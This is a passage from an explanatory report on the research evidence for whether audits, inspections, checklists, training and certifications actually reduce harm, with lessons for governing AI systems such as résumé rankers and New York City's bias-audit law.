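The changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money. Checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency remains valuable.

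Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants on the old terms without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of the plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, with 73 percent of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found 59 percent of the plants over the limit and 19 percent in that range. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it is cheaper to write down a number that just passes than to document a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

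The new terms cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new terms, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the trial. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39 percent of the particle readings under the new terms still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent when the colleges measured.

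About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. The regulator's files suggest a reason. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than 50 percent above the limit. In the cost model's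 terms, better audits made detection more likely for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a penalty worth avoiding.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The bonus may have mattered, since reported pollution at the plants on the new terms jumped when it began, at the start of the second year. A few extremely dirty plants on the old terms also account for part of the difference in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

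Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now makes the assignments, and neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence them.

### Twice as many inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment that the researchers and the regulator ran during the same years. They doubled the rate at which government inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants, but compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors could not decide where the extra visits went, because the researchers required those to be assigned at random too.

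Doubling the inspections probably had a weak effect because the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and sometimes visited those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the regulator punished. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the experiment directly measured the weak effect of doubling the inspections.

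A government that reported only the number of inspections would have considered the second experiment a great success. A company that reports how many AI assessments it completed this year uses the same kind of figure.

### Workplace inspections in California

Randomly assigned inspections can reduce harm. California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected firms, and the cost of workers' compensation claims, which cover medical care and lost wages, fell by 26 percent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival. The fall in injuries seemed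 to last for at least five years, the longest period they studied.

The researchers counted compensation claims rather than injuries in employers' logs. That choice is worth copying, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file or withhold a claim, but it can make logged injuries appear to rise. US employers must keep an injury log, and an inspector who finds gaps in it tells the employer to fill them. Levine (2012), testifying about the study to a House subcommittee, gave an example from the late 1980s. After the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled.

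The study provided weaker evidence than a clinical trial, although Levine told the subcommittee it was as strong as one. The state chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one of similar size in the same industry and region. For this reason, a U.S. Department of Labor review rated the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The review noted that the comparison group might include firms that the state had selected but inspectors had decided not to visit. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely. The study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, and it could not measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that inspectors never visit.

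The same researchers later found better data. OSHA had used a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the new data identified both the workplaces selected and those not selected. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time if inspections had no effect. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive", which seems fair.

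The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. The two figures measure somewhat different things. The 3 percent is an average for all the workplaces that won the lottery, including the fifth or so that inspectors never reached. Inspectors also later visited about a quarter of the losers, which narrows the gap between the groups. The 9 percent is the effect of an actual inspection and covers a longer period. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the three researchers present it beside the California figure as evidence that the benefit is widespread. They may well be right, but the 3 percent comes from the analysis they committed to before seeing the results.

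They also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. The agency tended to choose workplaces with bad injury records. It could instead have used a statistical model to choose those most likely to improve after a visit, or those likely to have the most injuries in the years ahead. An AI governance team that can only test a few systems properly faces the same choice, and testing the systems with the most past complaints may not help most.

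### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks the patient's identity, the site of the operation, allergies and antibiotics, and its members introduce themselves by name and role. The checklist is meant to get team members to talk to one another, though it also creates a record.

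Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications from 11 to 7 percent. Thousands of hospitals took an interest, and Britain's health service began a national program within weeks.

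Surgical safety checklists could be studied at full scale in Ontario, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period.

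| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not statistically significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not statistically significant) |
| Introduction | Local project leaders, full-time data collectors, visits from the lead researchers | Public reporting requirement; nearly all hospitals ran some training or other special program |

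Neither study was randomized. Both compared hospitals with their own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. Before each pilot hospital introduced the checklist, researchers told it about weaknesses they had found, which might have helped by itself. About 60 percent of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10 percent in the pilot, so Ontario had fewer deaths to prevent. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so they don't prove that the checklist had no effect. But it is very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths there, as the pilot might have led people to expect.

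In the first half of 2013, nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations. Hospitals usually had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, record whether the team had completed it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, did not believe the figures. In an editorial published with the study and excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, he suggested that the checklist had probably failed because teams were not really using it.

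Observers elsewhere have found such gaps. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and colleagues watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed that teams always completed the part of the checklist due before the first cut. They never saw a team carry out every item. Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in five British hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87 percent of them, but the check at the end of the operation in only 9 percent. Even when teams did the earlier check, they shared all the required information only about half the time. Nobody observed a comparable sample in Ontario during the study periods, so Leape's explanation remains plausible but unproven.

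The checklist may still work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it in two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time in random order, so that they could compare specialties using it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, but too few patients died to rule out chance. The trial covered only two hospitals, and staff knew whether they were using the checklist. The trial still gives better evidence than either of the larger studies that the checklist can prevent harm when a hospital introduces it carefully. Care in the operating room also changed in the pilot, where the share of patients who received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent.

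A company that wants human review of AI decisions could come closest to the Norwegian trial by introducing the review in one department at a time, in random order, and counting the errors that reach customers. A log in which reviewers mark every decision "reviewed" would resemble Ontario's reports.

### Phishing training

Many companies make employees take yearly security training and send them fake phishing emails that imitate a criminal's attempt to steal a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested both practices at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees.

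The yearly training was not part of the randomized experiment, but employees had completed it at different times. If it worked and then wore off, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less often. The researchers found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the training and how often they clicked.

The experiment tested training that appears immediately after someone clicks a link in a test email. The researchers randomly assigned employees to see one of several kinds of training page after a click, or to a comparison group that got no training. Some pages gave general advice and others explained the warning signs in that email. Some required employees to answer questions. On average, the training groups' failure rate on later tests was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the comparison group's.

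The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A company could therefore appear to improve by sending emails that were easier to recognize as fake. By the end of the eight months, more than half the employees had clicked on at least one of the emails.

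In about three-quarters of cases, people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to fall for later emails, but this may only mean that careful people are more likely to finish training. The study took place at one organization and measured clicks on fake emails, not actual break-ins, so it doesn't establish that no training works. An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months. It also found that training people after they clicked didn't make them more resistant, and may have made them more likely to click. A button for reporting suspicious emails was more useful, because some employees reported new attacks within minutes.

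If AI training resembles phishing training, a company will learn very little about how its employees use AI from the attendance lists that can satisfy the EU's AI literacy duty. It could learn more by training some employees a few months before the others and comparing how often each group pastes confidential data into an unapproved chatbot.

### Covert tests at airports

Covert tests measure whether a control works without relying on the control's own records. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration the same day. Neither the length of the lines nor the number of bags searched would have revealed the screeners' failures.

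These figures need caution because they come from a leak, the full results are classified, and the testers were insiders who may have known the weak points better than most attackers would. In 2017 the department's inspector general tested checkpoints again. The published summary described weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but gave no failure rate. A source told ABC that a failure rate of about 80 percent was "in the ballpark". Nobody outside the government can tell whether the two rounds were equally hard, so the drop from 95 percent to about 80 doesn't show that screening improved.

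Test results also depend on who runs the tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been testing its own screeners with role players, and that screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests. The TSA concluded that its own results had probably overstated their performance. Finding a weakness also does not ensure that it gets fixed. The TSA set up a formal process in 2015 for fixing weaknesses found in covert tests, but the GAO reported in 2019 that by September 2018, nine weaknesses had entered the process and the TSA had not formally resolved any of them, though it may have made partial repairs.

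Schneier himself has defended some security theater. His 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater* described the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborns to prevent abduction. By his figures, strangers had taken about 233 babies from American hospitals and similar settings in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births. The bracelets could do little to reduce a risk that was already tiny, but they were cheap and calmed parents whose fear far exceeded the risk. He made a similar argument about tamper-resistant packaging for medicines, which a poisoner with a syringe can defeat. He wrote that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that theater can be worth its cost when people feel much less safe than they are.

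This defense depends on knowing the real risk. Schneier could count abductions and compare them with parents' fears. A company that uses a résumé ranker usually has no comparable count of harms, so it can't tell whether a reassuring certificate corrects an exaggerated fear or hides a real problem.

### Applying the results to AI

The evidence on auditors' incentives in Gujarat probably applies most directly to AI, because companies normally hire their own AI auditors, as audited parties did in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of. The colleges' repeat measurements would also be easy to copy. A second tester could run the freight company's old applications through its résumé ranker and compare the results with the first auditor's. Both testers would need the same version of the software, because a vendor can replace a model in less time than the roughly ten days the colleges typically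 took to repeat an auditor's measurements. Unannounced tests would also help, because a vendor that knows the test date could supply a specially tuned model. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to switch on their pollution filters for the day.

But those repeat measurements worked because every pollutant had a numerical limit and the regulator punished the worst violations. An honest auditor might accurately report that the ranker shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, but the report may change nothing if no one has decided how large a gap is acceptable.

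Covert tests could be used on people who review AI decisions, for instance by adding known errors to their queue. The checklist studies suggest caution about scaling up such reviews. They may work well in a pilot run by enthusiasts, but less well when the law also requires them at companies whose managers only want a record that the review was done.

Harm is often much harder to measure in AI. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions, and an injured worker has a reason to file a claim. A few AI harms are nearly as easy to count. A company can check a sample of its chatbot's answers for fabrications, or compare how often its ranker selects men and women. Wrongful rejections are harder to count, because the company never sees those applicants work. It could interview a random sample of rejected applicants to see how many deserved an offer. This would take recruiters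 some time, but the resulting figure wouldn't depend on the ranker's own scores.

Effects on rare harms are even harder to measure. The Ontario researchers studied more than 200,000 operations and still could not tell whether checklists had prevented a fifth of deaths or none. The freight company's tool reads about 2,000 résumés a month, so even a sound before-and-after comparison would miss the effect of a control that prevented one serious mistake a year. The company also cannot rely on its count of reported AI incidents, because the number will probably rise when employees get an easier way to report them, just as recorded injuries rose after OSHA fined factories for keeping poor logs.

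## Large-sample studies of certificates and compliance programs

Experiments like the one in Gujarat are rare, because governments seldom let researchers decide which companies get which auditor. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate, and by 2005 they had adopted the ISO 9000 quality management standards at more than 560,000 locations. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of certified and uncertified workplaces over many years, but they have to work out whether the certificate caused any differences they find.

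### Which companies seek certificates

Certified factories can have fewer injuries than uncertified ones mostly because of selection: safer factories may be more likely to apply. Suppose certified factories have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 6, a gap that a certifier could advertise as making certified factories a third safer. Suppose also that the rates were 4.5 and 6.4 before the certified factories applied. Injuries then fell by 0.5 at the certified factories and by 0.4 at the rest, so certification could account for only about 0.1 of the 2-injury gap.

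Selection can also favor companies with a bad record, which join a program to improve their image. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. At the time, the program had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members who ignored it. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined.

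Researchers deal with selection by matching, as in the California inspection study, or by comparing changes over time instead of levels. Neither method helps when something else changes at the same time as certification. A new plant manager determined to reduce injuries may apply for a certificate in her first month, and researchers will then attribute any reduction she achieves to the certificate.

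### ISO 14001 and the plants that do not follow it

ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, requires a plant to write an environmental policy, set goals, assign responsibilities, train staff, measure its progress and correct problems. The standard sets no limit on pollution, so a plant that pollutes heavily can qualify if it has the required system and a commitment to improve.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with pollution law. They tried to correct for selection bias by modeling which facilities would become certified. That correction depends on assumptions about why companies apply, but the result is evidence against dismissing the standard as paperwork.

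But an average can hide large differences among certified plants. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) looked at how well each facility implemented the standard as well as whether it was certified, and found that the quality of implementation affected environmental performance. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, companies that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems showed no statistically significant advantage over companies that had never adopted the standard. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how well its holder has implemented the standard.

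This is the clearest large-sample evidence of policy-practice decoupling among certified companies, but it doesn't fully solve the selection problem. Plants that implement a standard carefully are probably careful about other things too, and might have polluted less even without it. Weak implementation could also still have a benefit too small for the study to detect.

Olivier Boiral, a management professor in Quebec, examined nine certified industrial organizations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007). He found that the standard was often only superficially integrated into daily work, and that staff made a ceremonial show of conformity to satisfy outsiders. His later paper *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012) compares certification with a university degree, which some students earn by learning the subject and others by cramming before the exam.

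Nine organizations are too few to show how common ceremonial compliance is. In Boiral's own study of the quality standard, *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003), some interviewees complied for show, but others were "quality enthusiasts" who thought the standard improved their work. Ferron Vilchez sensibly concludes that managers can adopt a standard, decline it, or adopt it symbolically. A study that records only whether an organization is certified can't distinguish real adoption from symbolic adoption.

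### ISO 9001 and real benefits

ISO 9001 is the standard in the ISO 9000 family that companies can be certified to. A certified company must define how it makes its product, follow that definition, record defects and deal with their causes. The evidence on the standard's business effects is fairly good, despite its reputation for bureaucracy.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted the ISO 9001 standard with similar companies that didn't, nearly 1,000 in total. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business in the following years. Among the companies that survived, sales and employment grew faster at the adopters. Average pay also grew faster there, although critics had feared that writing down every procedure would turn skilled jobs into routine ones and lower their pay.

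The results for safety were weaker. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard is meant to improve products and processes, so there was little reason to expect more. A certificate can accompany real benefits to a company but provide almost no evidence about harms the standard was not written to prevent.

The survival figures probably reflect some selection. A company that expects to close next year has little reason to pay for certification, and matching on size and industry doesn't account for its owners' expectations. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) faced the same problem with listed manufacturers in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, so they used several comparison groups to test whether the choice of group determined the result. The size and timing of the financial gain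 varied with the group, but three years after certification the certified companies were doing better financially than every comparison group.

Corbett and colleagues attributed the financial gains mainly to higher productivity. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, used 11 years of data on American factories and found that certified factories grew faster, but that improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. Terlaak and King interpreted the certificate as a signal that attracted customers who had few other ways to judge a factory.

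Both explanations can be true, at different companies or even at the same one. But sales growth alone is poor evidence that a control works. An AI vendor's customers are in much the same position as the buyers who struggled to learn about their suppliers.

### Certificates for workplace safety

Studies of safety certificates avoid this problem when they count injuries. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, was an international standard for managing workplace health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it certified a company's management system but set no maximum rate of harm.

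In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched confidential records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, and that after certification, injuries and illnesses fell by about 20 percent relative to comparable workplaces.

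That is a large effect for a standard made up of procedures. Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, has publicized the study. It is good evidence that a management-system certificate can go with less harm, and it is more persuasive than the financial studies because it uses injury data. But employers report the injuries in the government survey, so changes in record-keeping could again distort the figures. Certificates also weren't assigned at random, so a determined new manager could still be the reason for both the certificate and the lower injury rate.

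Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on the US stock market. They measured "abnormal" performance, which is the change at a certified company beyond that expected from similar companies. Safety, sales growth, labor productivity and profitability all improved by this measure. The gains were larger at companies with complex, tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one step quickly reached the next. A formal system may help most where no single employee can see the whole process.

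These results are evidence against the view that all certification is theater. But they are compatible with Aravind and Christmann's findings, because an average improvement of 20 percent could come from large reductions at some workplaces and none at others.

### When companies keep their promises

A company can also promise to police itself without seeking a certificate. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The agency expects these companies to prevent a repeat, so reporting a violation is also a kind of commitment.

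In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used this program to study when such commitments lead to better compliance. Their sample was industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

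The effect of close surveillance fits the cost model, in which a higher chance of detection makes a paper control less attractive. The effect of threats fits less easily. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a threat can weaken a company's own sense that it ought to comply, leaving it to do the minimum. Officials may instead direct threats at companies they already distrust, in which case the companies were reluctant before they were threatened. Short and Toffel took account of past compliance, but an inspector may know things about a plant that aren't in a database.

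Either way, they conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Promising to change is least likely to work for the companies that most need to change. This is a problem for AI rules that let providers classify their own systems, since the providers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to choose the lower category.

Activists can monitor companies alongside regulators. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's account of the study for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes Short's view that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". They need information to do this, and the EU's decision to remove providers' reasons from its public AI database makes their monitoring harder.

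### Responsibility, training and evaluation

Companies usually adopt several controls at once, so it is hard to know which ones matter. Researchers have an unusual chance to separate the effects of American diversity programs, because employers adopted different programs in different years and large employers must report the sex and race of their workforce to the government each year by job type.

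*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined those reports for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace introduced each program. It tracked the share of management jobs held by white women, Black women and Black men. It compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between good and bad employers could not produce the result.

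They sorted the programs into three approaches:

- assigning responsibility, through a written plan with goals, a committee or a full-time diversity manager
- changing managers' behavior, through diversity training and by including diversity in managers' performance evaluations
- reducing isolation, through mentoring and networks

Workplaces that made someone responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of holding a management job rose by about 19 percent for white women, 27 percent for Black women and 12 percent for Black men. Mentoring and networks had modest effects. Training and evaluations had the least effect, and after diversity training the odds for Black women fell by about 7 percent. All four worked better at workplaces that had also made someone responsible.

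A workplace that appoints a committee may have just hired a chief executive who cares about the subject, and the comparison over time can't rule that out. Some of the survey answers also relied on people remembering what their employer did decades earlier. Still, it would be odd if enthusiasm led companies to appoint committees but not to run training, and the difference between those two programs is the most useful part of the study for AI governance.

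This is weak support for the freight company's committee of five, because the diversity committees had a yearly measure of their results. Their companies had to count managers by sex and race every year, so members could see whether last year's plan had worked and whom to ask if it hadn't. An AI committee that receives only completed questionnaires has no such measure to be responsible for. The freight company could provide one by reporting each quarter how often the ranker rejects applicants whom a recruiter would have interviewed after reading the résumé without the ranker's score.

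### What auditors write down and what changes

Certificates depend on auditors, and audit records can show what auditors notice. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of multinational brands' supplier factories in 66 countries. Auditors check these factories for violations such as unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits.

The number of violations recorded depended partly on who did the audit. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. They also recorded fewer when the factory paid for the audit, which is consistent with the Gujarat experiment. The researchers adjusted for differences among factories, but without a second measurement like the one the engineering colleges provided, they couldn't tell how many violations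 each team missed.

An accurate audit can still lead to no useful change. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae classified more than 300 corrective actions from about 70 safety audit reports by what each action would change. Corrective actions are the fixes an auditor asks for after finding a problem. Most addressed paperwork and administrative arrangements (updating a site's register of ladders, say), and far fewer dealt with a physical hazard (replacing a broken ladder, say).

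Correcting a document can save someone's life if, for example, the written procedure for isolating a machine leaves out one of its power sources. Supervisors may also repair obvious hazards on the spot, and those repairs never appear in an audit report. Hutchinson and colleagues studied what the actions addressed, not whether injuries fell afterwards. But managers who count closed actions as proof of safer work would be wrong about most of the actions in this sample. A company can repeat the classification itself using only its audit reports.

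Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, argue from Australian experience that audits of safety systems have become a ritual instead of a way to improve health and safety. The explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two workers in 1998, shows how much such an audit can overlook. Andrew Hopkins recounts in *Lessons from Longford* (2000) that a team from Esso's parent company had assessed the plant's safety management system about six months before the explosion and reported favorably. Esso had planned a systematic study of the hazards in the part of the plant that exploded but had never carried it out.

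Longford's audits may be typical of those that precede major accidents, but not of audits in general. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) identifies nine kinds of audit failure, based on statements in 44 major accident reports about what an audit could have prevented if it had gone differently. The method shows what investigators expect of a good audit, but because it starts with accidents, it leaves out every audit that found a hazard in time. Investigators also know where the fatal weakness was, which the auditors did not.

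### What the older standards imply for ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, so even the first companies to earn a certificate had held one for less than three years by December 2026. Corbett and colleagues needed three years of post-certification data before their result held against every comparison group. It is therefore early to expect reliable evidence of this standard's effect on harm, and the older standards are a better-tested guide to what that effect might be.

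These studies suggest that the average effect could be real. OHSAS 18001 also consisted of policies, roles, internal audits and reviews, and injuries fell at the workplaces that adopted it. But a factory that sets up such a system already knows much of what hurts people and how to prevent it, such as by putting guards on machines and railings on platforms. A company that finds its chatbot inventing refund policies has fewer proven remedies, so the same management system may add meetings without fixing as many problems.

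Simple comparisons between certified and uncertified companies will probably overstate the certificate's effect at first. Large cloud and AI companies were among the first to obtain it, and their security departments already handled several other certificates. If certified companies report fewer harmful failures than uncertified ones in 2027, much of the gap may have existed before the standard did. A fair study would need each company's failure rate before and after certification.

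Such a study is feasible for résumé rankers. Researchers could run a fixed set of applications through the products of 40 vendors every six months, recording how often each product reverses its ranking when only the applicant's name changes. As vendors gained certificates, the researchers could compare changes in their reversal rates with changes at vendors still waiting for an audit. Waiting vendors make a better comparison group than vendors with no interest in certification because they, like the certified vendors, wanted the certificate. The researchers would have to keep the applications secret from the vendors.

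They should also record how thoroughly each vendor implements the standard. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake that Aravind and Christmann identified, and could report "no average effect" even if half the vendors had really improved.

A buyer can't wait for this study, but can ask for more than the certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a stated scope, which may cover only one product line or one office, so the freight company should first check that it includes the ranker it is buying. It could then ask what problems auditors found at the last two audits and what the vendor changed in response. If every change was a revised policy or an updated register, the audits may have improved only the vendor's files. A vendor that withdrew a model, changed its training data or lowered the number of cases per reviewer can show that an audit affected the product.

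## Studies of published AI documentation

A customer can ask a vendor what its ISO/IEC 42001 auditors found, but the answer usually stays private. Researchers can study compliance documents in bulk only where companies publish them. The best-studied collection comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### What Local Law 144 requires

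New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year and calculated how often it favors each sex, racial or ethnic group, and combination of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results prominently on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for another kind of review, but the employer only has to provide one if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

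This law sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results can be. An employer whose tool picks men twice as often as women complies in full by publishing the figures, although the ordinary laws against discrimination still apply. The city relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid employers with bad figures and employers to demand fairer tools from their vendors.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the law, so they depend on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to act on their complaints.

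The most important provision turned out to be the definition of a covered tool. To be covered, software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

These conditions depend as much on how the employer uses the software as on the software itself. Suppose the freight company counts the ranker's score as 40 percent of a hiring decision, and experience and references as 30 percent each. The law covers the ranker because its score outweighs every other criterion. If the company changes the weights to 35 percent each for the score and experience and 30 percent for references, the law no longer applies. Yet if recruiters still open only the top 20 résumés, the score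 alone rules out everyone else, whatever the official weights. The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, doesn't have to publish that decision, and faces no formal procedure for challenging it. The vendor, which knows the software best, has no duties under the law.

### Searching 391 employers

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as a determined job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed.

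| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leaned toward professional jobs because most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. It also drew on a list that included employers whose audits the researchers had found in an earlier search, so 5 percent may be too high for employers in general. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

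Nobody knows how many of these employers the law covered, so it doesn't follow that 95 percent of them broke it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a Spanish employment agency, comes close to that conclusion when it describes the sample as "391 covered employers". Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell from a missing document whether a company has broken the law, because they can't see whether the law applies to it. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, with different legal consequences.

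| Why a searcher finds nothing | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the tool is covered and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and is withholding it | Yes, if the tool is covered |
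| It sends the notice by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the document somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may have been right. One employer had published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool didn't require an audit.

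Null compliance is worse than a low compliance rate. If a city knows that 40 percent of restaurants have skipped a hygiene inspection, it can send inspectors to them and see next year whether the figure has fallen. New York cannot calculate the equivalent figure for hiring tools, so it can't tell whether its law is working. The EU partly avoids this problem by requiring providers to register systems they class as not high-risk.

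### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

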